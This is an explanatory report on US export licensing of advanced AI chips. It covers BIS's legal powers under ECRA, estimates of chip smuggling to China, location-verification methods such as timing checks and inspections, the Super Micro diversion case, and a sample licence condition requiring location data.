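# Location data as a condition of export licences for AI chips

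## Export licences and the tracking of AI chips

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good to a particular buyer abroad for a particular use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 gives BIS this power, and BIS sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, the EAR have restricted sales of the most powerful chips for training and running AI, mainly to keep them out of China.

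Chips have still reached China. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Caro (2026) compares the two statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* and argues that nobody had settled who is responsible for knowing where the chips go. One proposed answer is for BIS to license a sale only if someone undertakes to supply data on where the chips are.

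### Which chips, and which buyers

The EAR sort goods by classification number. BIS began controlling advanced chips in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Number 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that contain a controlled chip but belong under another heading, such as encryption equipment. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Under the 2023 revision, the top class began at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, has a TPP of a little under 16,000.

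Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer's ownership and the use. The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Sellers need a licence to ship to countries on several BIS lists, including Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Sales in those five countries to buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent don't need a licence if the seller files reports.

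A seller needs a licence for a sale anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) dates this rule to November 2023.

The control on use is new. For years BIS held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009. Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides D:5 or Macau companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, roughly that of 760 H100s. Location data can show that a chip has gone to a forbidden country, but they reveal little about who owns the buyer or who is renting the chip's computing power.

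The EAR also distinguish three kinds of transaction. An export sends an item out of the United States. The text of § 734.13 reproduced by CustomsMobile treats goods that only pass through a country on the way as exports to their final destination. A reexport, in BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, in *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country. A Malaysian data centre that sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia therefore makes an in-country transfer, while a sale to a firm in Shenzhen would be a reexport. Under the November rule, a data centre may need a licence even when nothing moves, if it begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

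Many of these goods never enter the United States, since factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips. The EAR apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept that rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

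### Conditions, exceptions and mandates

A licence covers the items, uses and parties in the application unless a condition narrows it, according to BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*. A condition is a term that BIS writes into the licence and the holder must obey. Some conditions also bind the buyer, and the applicant must tell consignees and end users which ones apply to them. A guide from the National Law Review gives duties to report, keep records and supply end-use statements as typical examples.

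BIS used to include many reminders in licences of rules that applied anyway, such as the ban on reexport without permission. It stopped the general use of several of these reminders in December 2014, as its *Standard License Condition FAQs* explain, so a licence condition today is more likely to add a duty than to repeat an existing one. A data access condition would add a duty to give the regulator location data in a stated form and at stated times.

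A licence exception lets a seller ship without an individual licence as long as the sale meets terms in the EAR. Those terms can include reporting, but BIS sets them by general rule rather than for each buyer. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user, which may then receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

A mandate is a statute in which Congress orders BIS to require something, rather than just permitting it to. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips, would be one.

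BIS can attach conditions only to licences it issues, and until recently many of the riskiest sales needed no licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The paperwork looked valid when the shipments left, and prosecutors say neither destination required a licence at the time, so BIS had no licence to attach a condition to. The November rule closes much of that gap for the five added countries, but not for US-owned buyers there.

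### From the designer to the data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers. Some data centres buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mounts the chips in complete machines. Still others buy from a reseller, which usually gets its stock from a distributor. There are only a few big distributors but many resellers, which are mostly small and spread around the world.

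Suppose a server builder in California sells 500 machines through a distributor and a reseller to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS first learns of the deal from the licence application, which lists the buyer, quantity and stated use. It can see the deal again when the exporter files the shipment details in the Automated Export System, a government database, before the goods leave. After that, BIS receives no routine information about the machines. The reseller may keep them in a warehouse until it finds a customer who will pay more, or the data centre may take delivery and sell half of them. Either sale could need a new licence, but BIS will learn of it only if someone applies for one or reports the sale, or if an investigator discovers it.

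By then, BIS has a running total of shipments but no count of the machines on site. Its general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, although BIS does require them from data centres with validated end user status.

Liability also weakens along the same chain. A foreign reseller that violates the EAR is liable, and BIS can impose a civil penalty by itself. An arrest requires the Justice Department and often an extradition, and investigators may be unable to obtain the reseller's records without help from the reseller's government. Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of the planned diversion. They must ask questions when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid the answers, but neither duty requires them to track each machine.

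BIS can still send officials to check that goods are where they should be after delivery, which is called a post-shipment verification. The allegations in the Super Micro prosecution illustrate how such a check can go wrong. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the company conspired to send servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025; according to the indictment, the team was looking at dummies that did not work, and the real servers had already gone. The indictment also describes a recording made that December, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, which showed Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, helping to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another using a hair dryer. Prosecutors say Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as a law firm's assistant.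 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant.

Inspectors who count boxes and stickers check only the labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and, as a stronger check, use the cryptographic key stored inside a powered-on chip to verify its identity.

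### How many chips have gone astray

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the diversion of chips to China as beyond dispute and its exact volume as unknown. The best current estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI, is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were diverted through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At 660,000, smuggled chips would provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and at the top of the range they would provide most of it.

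Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It added up the public allegations of diversion, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese sellers in the resale market by the volume each one probably handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it also considers a tenth or well over half plausible. The estimate also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, which make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling it is based on. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites.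 Nobody has shown in court where the other 50,000 are, or that they went to China.

Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence because they are not independent. The ChinaTalk figure starts from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI based the resale part of its model on the same work. Still, the public allegations alone describe a trade far too large to be a few people carrying chips in their luggage.

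All these figures count hardware that entered China. They leave out Chinese companies' use of rented machines in other countries, which location data would not reveal either.

### Five levels of data access

"Access to location data" can mean anything from a spreadsheet that a company keeps on file to a live map that a regulator can view. This range can be divided into five levels.

1. Records kept on file. A company must create location records and keep them for a set time. BIS sees nothing until it takes some further step.
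2. Records produced on request. BIS asks, and the company must hand the records over. BIS picks the moment, but the company knows that someone is looking.
3. Periodic reports. The company sends data on a fixed schedule. Data centres with validated end user status already report to BIS twice a year.
4. Reports when something is wrong. The company, or a third party, watches the chips and alerts BIS only if one turns up in the wrong place or stops responding.
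5. Direct access to live data. BIS officials consult the location system themselves, whenever they like, and no company decides what to send them.

The level determines who starts the exchange and how recent the data are, but not the format. A company required to report twice a year can send either a scanned letter or a file that BIS's computers automatically check against its licences. The choice makes a large difference to an agency that has to track thousands of machines.

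The burden does not rise steadily from one level to the next. Reporting only problems may produce very little paperwork, but someone still has to monitor every chip continuously. BIS also cannot tell from a lack of reports whether all is well or the monitor is careless or dishonest. CSET therefore recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting any departure from it, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a BIS-certified third party operate the servers that would run the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

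Live access would spare BIS from relying on a company's word, but only if BIS has the people and software to read the data. Avellar and Grunewald describe an agency with a small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. More frequent data are also not necessarily more accurate. The count of 2,107 servers would have gone into a periodic report unchanged. A signal from the chips themselves might have exposed the dummies. One example is a timing check, which uses how fast a chip replies to a known server to limit how far away the chip can be.

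### Three questions

Disputes over location data and licences tend to mix three separate questions. One is whether BIS may require the data, which depends on what ECRA and the EAR permit. The answer could change with the level of tracking, since a power to demand records does not obviously include a power to watch a live feed.

It is hard to tell whether BIS has ever made location data a condition of an export licence for AI chips, because individual licences are mostly confidential and the public record consists largely of general rules and announcements.

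The last question is whether Congress must require location data as a licence condition. If BIS lacks the power to do so, only a statute can supply it. A mandate could still matter even if BIS has the power, because an agency may leave a power unused and one administration may drop what another began. This can happen quickly. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

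## How a chip's location can be checked

A licence can only require location data that somebody can collect. Officials or auditors can visit a data centre, watch it on video or ask its owner to send in particular chips. A timing check works remotely, and most recent proposals for tracking AI chips rely on it.

### How a timing check works

No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the computer that sent it. The exchange has four steps.

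1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a long random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

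The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Only a holder of the private key can produce it, but anyone with the public key can check it. The formula for the distance is short:

largest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal's travel out and back. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds 100 km to the possible distance.

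Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 12 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 1,200 km away, so it can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. It could be in Hong Kong, or it could be in Singapore with a slow connection. A reply rules out Hong Kong only if it arrives in less than 26 milliseconds.

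This calculation assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, but radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a chip that replies in 12 milliseconds could be up to 1,800 km away. That still rules out Hong Kong, but the longest reply time that does so drops from 26 milliseconds to about 17. A regulator who expects well-equipped smugglers would use the stricter limit.

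On an ordinary network, chips look farther away than they are because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and chips need time to compute their signatures. Landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to the data centres they check. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and the system's operator could rent them from cloud companies.

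Using several landmarks narrows the area. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, gets a reply from the same chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km of that city, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. That places it outside Singapore, which is about 300 km away. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait.

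GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that they are also easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the options and concluded that timing checks are much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have since built a rudimentary timing check for Nvidia's H100.

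### What a reply proves

A quick reply proves that something holding the chip's private key was within a certain distance of the landmark at that moment. It doesn't identify the building, the owner or the customer whose programs are running on the chip. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check "would reveal nothing about what's going on inside the chip". This privacy should make buyers more willing to accept the method.

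The proof depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key to another device, that device could answer from an approved site while the chip worked elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes protecting this key as the main security issue for remote location checks. James Petrie of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts its key directly on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools, but a shipment of AI servers can be worth enough to cover their cost.

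In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small proof-of-concept tests, but a tracking system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

An operator can also interfere with the timing. Slowing the replies is easy, but it only widens the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole globe, and AI Frontiers notes that such a vague result would look suspicious. Making a distant chip seem close is a more serious threat. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined smuggler might use faster connections to shorten the delay, or take control of a landmark and falsify its measurements. They recommend a central register of where each chip should be and a dense network of landmarks near places with a high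 risk of diversion.

The biggest gap in location checks is the period before a chip is installed. A chip in a shipping container or warehouse has no power or network connection, so it can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald say that a timing check would miss any diversion during this period. If the chips then go to a smuggler's data centre, its operator has a strong reason to stop them from responding. In practice, inspectors would usually detect smuggling from a missing response, and seldom from a response sent from China.

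Hardware failure explains very few missing replies. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Operators there replaced about 0.45 per cent of the GPUs a year, or nine in every 2,000. If 300 chips from a shipment of 2,000 don't reply, hardware failure can't be the reason. There could still be an innocent cause, such as network trouble or chips the buyer hasn't finished installing, so someone has to ask the buyer and check the answer.

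### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software for managing data centres that includes part of a tracking system. It lets a customer monitor all its GPUs from one place. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on power use, temperature, workload, errors and software settings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The program can read this information but can't change anything on the GPU. Nvidia said the service was optional and that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

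The portal sorts machines into "compute zones", groups that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. Nvidia did not mention timing checks in this announcement, but according to Avellar and Grunewald, it separately confirmed that it was developing a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers.

The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge. Nvidia added an attestation check, which runs every day or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but it does not by itself show where the GPU is.

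Fleet Intelligence covers three generations of data-centre GPUs: Hopper, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation works only on the two newer generations, so a customer with an H100 gets reports from the server's software without the cryptographic check. The working prototype on the H100 suggests that this limitation comes from Nvidia's service, not the chip.

Nvidia's cloud service receives the data, and the customer sees it. Neither the December nor the May announcement provided for sending anything to BIS. As long as the software was optional, it could do little against smuggling, since a smuggler could decline to install it.

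That changed on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. The company also plans on-site checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

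EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool now uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites, rather than only displaying a location the customer has entered. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia appears to rely on commercial incentives to enforce it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. A firm that buys its servers from a small reseller may have no partner status to lose. Nvidia would also be checking on its own customers, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

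### Costs and the CSET assessment

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's internal software, or firmware, would cost less than $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year by their estimate, or $5,000 to $25,000 per server if there were 500. They consider these sums low compared with the profits of the big chip designers, who would write the firmware and set up the landmarks.

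The running costs are less certain than those figures suggest. Avellar and Grunewald take them from the 2024 IAPS paper, but the summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of setting up a system and maintaining it for several years at less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald's figures add up to at least $7.5 million over three years for the landmarks alone. Even the top of the range is small for an industry where single orders are worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the estimate covers only software and servers, and BIS or someone else would also have to pay investigators to follow up on missing chips.

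CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers compared methods of location verification on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. GPS, for example, is accurate but insecure. A company's own inventory list is easy to repeat, but BIS would have to trust the company.

On these criteria, CSET found timing checks and physical inspections the most feasible methods. It judged timing checks more robust than other remote location methods, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in their chips. Timing checks are also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore favours a centralised timing system, with inspectors to investigate the leads it produces, but would let companies try different methods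 before BIS chooses one.

CSET expects such a system to help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. This conclusion is more guarded than the 2024 IAPS paper's, and it fits the evidence better, because nobody has yet published results from a large fleet of chips whose operators were trying to cheat.

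The two most recent studies disagree about random requests to mail in chips. Avellar and Grunewald give the method their top rating for effectiveness, the same as timing checks and on-site inspections, while CSET ranks it below both. The method is appealing partly because an official gets to examine the actual chip, but each request creates work for everyone involved.

The proposals also differ on who starts a check. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. Under CSET's centralised system, the body in charge would verify locations itself and report only the exceptions. A licence condition written for one system would not fit the other, even though both use the same signals.

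### Inspecting the chips in person

BIS already inspects goods abroad, and an inspector can see things that a timing check doesn't reveal, such as how many machines are in the building and who seems to be running it. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a visit would work. The company first sends the licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the server racks. Inspectors then compare a random sample of machines with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. They can't notice that a machine is missing if it isn't on the list.

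Inspecting a random sample of chips is likely to reveal a large diversion. If a buyer has diverted a share *f* of its chips and an inspector asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are present is roughly (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. With a tenth of the chips missing, a sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. With half missing, a sample of seven would do so more than 99 per cent of the time. These odds hold only if the inspector picks the chips and can tell a real one from a fake.

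Return requests would check a chip's location without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Avellar and Grunewald argue that data centres already replace broken GPUs and could handle removing a few more. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

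Video inspections are cheaper than visits in person but easier to fake. A company could stage the scene or replace the camera feed with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor give staff unexpected instructions during a live tour, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They rate video inspections as moderately effective, below visits in person.

All these methods start from the sites and chips that a company has declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who concentrated on declared facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. Chip inspectors have the same problem, because a visit to an approved data centre can show that chips are missing but seldom where they went.

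### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 describes a buyer that prepared for inspections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, who worked in Super Micro's Taiwan office, directed executives at the buyer, a company in Southeast Asia, to order servers in its name. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the buyer. A shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

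The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Thousands of dummy servers allegedly hid these shipments, and some that had been used for Super Micro's own audit in August 2025 were used again for the Commerce Department's inspection.

Willy Sun, the broker with the hair dryer, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to charges including conspiracy to break export controls. His sentencing is set for September 2027, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw, who denies the charges, has left Super Micro's board. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after the company received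 a grand jury subpoena. Chang had not appeared in court by October 2026.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a new indictment in the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that some of the diversion was done for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with the missing processors, and its customers.

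Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, and it dismissed some employees for breaking company rules, according to Fortune (2026). Sun's plea supports the central claim that servers went to China through this buyer. The charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao remain unproven.

Switching on a few machines would have exposed the dummies, but a timing check would have been less conclusive. If the real servers left for China before anyone plugged them in, they would never have responded from Southeast Asia, and the buyer could have explained the lack of response by saying they were still in storage.

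A deadline would have removed that excuse. Suppose the sale had been licensed, and the licence had required every server to respond to a landmark within 90 days of delivery. The servers that left in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by about the time of the August audit, giving the auditors a reason to ask for them to be turned on and connected to a network. By then the servers would have been in China for roughly three months. The check would not have brought them back, but BIS could have refused to license the buyer's next order.

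## The Export Control Reform Act and the power to set conditions

The 90-day deadline that could have exposed the missing Super Micro servers would be a licence condition, and BIS can impose only the conditions that ECRA allows. None of ECRA's grants of power mentions location data, but several are broad, and together they almost certainly let BIS demand location reports from a company that wants a licence. BIS has a weaker legal basis for dictating a chip's features or tracking chips that have already left the country.

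### The grants of power

Section 4812 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". Section 4813(a) lists sixteen tasks for the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. BIS does most of this work. Six of the tasks matter for location data.

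| Clause of 4813(a) | What BIS may do | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| (5)(A) | Impose "conditions or restrictions" on US and foreign persons when it requires licences | Make location reports a term of the licence |
| (7) | Require "measures for compliance" with the controls | Make companies run location checks |
| (8) | Require and obtain information "necessary to carry out" the law | Collect the results |
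| (9) | Require identification of controlled items "to the extent feasible" | Register serial numbers and keys |
| (11) | "Monitor shipments and other means of transfer" | Look for chips that have moved |
| (16) | Take any other necessary action that no law prohibits | Fill gaps left by the other clauses |

Clause (5)(A) matters most because it doesn't limit what a condition can be about. It doesn't oblige BIS to ask for location data, since BIS only has to require licences "as appropriate". Clause (8) is wider in that it covers information from US and foreign persons whether or not they hold a licence. But the information must be necessary, so BIS has to be able to explain why enforcement depends on it. BIS could point to section 4811(9), in which Congress declared that export controls require "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation".

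Clause (11) is a less direct way for BIS to get location data than clause (8). A chip running in a rack is not a shipment, so to use clause (11), BIS would have to make the reasonable argument that it can detect transfers only by checking on chips that are not supposed to move.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave clause (16) its broadest reading in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In 2020, because of forced labour, the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive US exports. Changji objected that the clause creating the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, not to human rights. The judges replied that ECRA elsewhere names human rights as a purpose of export controls, so the listing fell "comfortably within" clause (16).

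Finding diverted chips is at least as close to the purpose of an export control law as punishing forced labour, so the same reasoning should cover location checks. However, the court applied a standard very favourable to the government and did not have to decide whether this was the best reading of the clause.

Section 4820(a) of the U.S. Code allows BIS to obtain "books, records, and any other information" from anyone subject to the law, issue subpoenas and carry out post-shipment verifications. Section 4815 requires quick licensing decisions with the participation of other agencies and forbids application fees. Congress added that most applications should take no more than 30 days.

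### A sample condition

Suppose BIS is willing to license the sale of 500 servers to a data centre in Malaysia, on these terms:

1. Register. Before shipment, the licence holder gives BIS the serial number and public key of every chip.
2. Feature. The licence holder ships only chips that can answer a timing check.
3. Checks. The end user has every chip answer an approved landmark server within 90 days of delivery and once a month after that.
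4. Reports. The licence holder sends BIS the results every month in a machine-readable file, and reports any chip that misses a check within five days.
5. Inspection. The end user lets US officials visit the site and switch on any chip they choose.
6. Resale. The end user does not sell or move a chip unless BIS approves and the new owner accepts these terms.
7. Costs. The licence holder pays for the landmark servers.

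The register is the easiest term to defend, because clause (9) explicitly provides for identification. A public key identifies a chip more reliably than a sticker does. The register should also be feasible, since the chips already contain the matching private keys.

Clauses (5)(A), (7) and (8) support the monthly checks and reports. The Malaysian data centre could plausibly dispute only how often it must prove where its chips are. It might accept that BIS needs to know the servers arrived, but deny that BIS needs monthly reports on them for years. BIS could answer that buyers can divert chips long after delivery, and that a buyer can stage a single count, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

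That answer becomes less convincing as BIS demands more. The word "information" is broad enough to cover a live feed that officials can consult at any hour, but BIS would have trouble showing that a live feed is necessary if monthly checks would reveal the same diversion nearly as soon. Section 4820(i) also requires BIS to keep the cost of reporting as low as effective enforcement allows, and to revise its requirements as information technology develops. This favours automatic reports over paperwork, although BIS's record-keeping rules raise separate questions about format.

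For inspections, BIS can rely on its express power to conduct post-shipment verifications. Section 4820 doesn't require an official to travel to the site, so a timing check run by BIS might itself count as a verification. But an American statute gives US officials no right to enter a building in Malaysia. The condition secures the buyer's consent to a visit, though the Malaysian government could still object.

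The costs term is the most likely to fail. Section 4815(c) bans any charge for filing a licence application or having BIS handle it, so the agency can't make applicants fund BIS's own landmark servers. A company that buys a service to comply with a licence it already has is paying for compliance rather than for its application, much as it would be if it paid its own auditors.

The distinction would be harder to maintain if BIS chose a single landmark operator and refused to consider an application until the company had paid that operator. The ban on fees doesn't specify that BIS must be the one charging them, so having companies pay a contractor might not avoid it. A per-chip charge paid to the Treasury would also raise a problem under the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports. BIS could reduce the risk by letting licence holders run their own landmarks or choose among several certified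 operators, or by paying for the landmark network out of its own budget.

### Requiring a feature in the chip

The feature term goes further than the others because it affects how a company makes its product, but the textual case for it is simple. Clause (5)(A) doesn't restrict conditions to paperwork, and a technical safeguard is a natural example of a "measure for compliance" under clause (7). BIS already treats chips differently according to technical properties such as total processing performance. If it may refuse to license a chip for being too powerful, it is hard to see why it may not also do so when the chip can't be traced.

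Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes the main published argument for this approach in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Burga proposed that BIS let each firm in certain countries import up to 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. Under Burga's draft rule, designers would apply to have each chip model certified. They would have to show that they and BIS could regularly verify that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, for example with a timing check, and that the feature would resist tampering or show signs of it.

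The proposal would amend a licence exception from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, but its legal claim doesn't depend on that rule. Burga argues that ECRA already authorises BIS to set conditions for access to licences, and cites a 2016 precedent in which BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it strongly enough. Cloud companies then built services to meet the standard.

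Burga's argument is more about policy than law, since it doesn't analyse the clauses of section 4813(a). The sample condition is also stricter than the encryption rule, which gave companies an easier route but kept the existing one. Under the sample condition, a chip that can't respond to a timing check can't be sold to the Malaysian buyer at all. Still, the precedent shows that BIS has long tied export rights to technical safeguards.

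An opponent would reply that ECRA is about the movement of goods, and that Congress uses more explicit language when it wants to change their design. An August 2025 amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have the Secretary require covered chips to have "a chip security mechanism that permits location verification" before export. The opponent would argue that this amendment would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power to impose such a requirement.

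The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in Changji's case. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the grounds for listing, and Changji argued that the bill would be pointless if the power already existed. The court said that the bill would settle a legal dispute and turn an option into a duty, and that an unenacted bill was no guide to the meaning of an existing law. The same reasoning would apply to a proposal to mandate location verification.

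There is little public evidence of whether BIS believes it has the power to require tracking. When reporters asked about mandatory tracking in March 2024, Alan Estevez, who then led the agency, talked about whether the technology was workable, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024). His answer is weak evidence that he thought BIS had the power.

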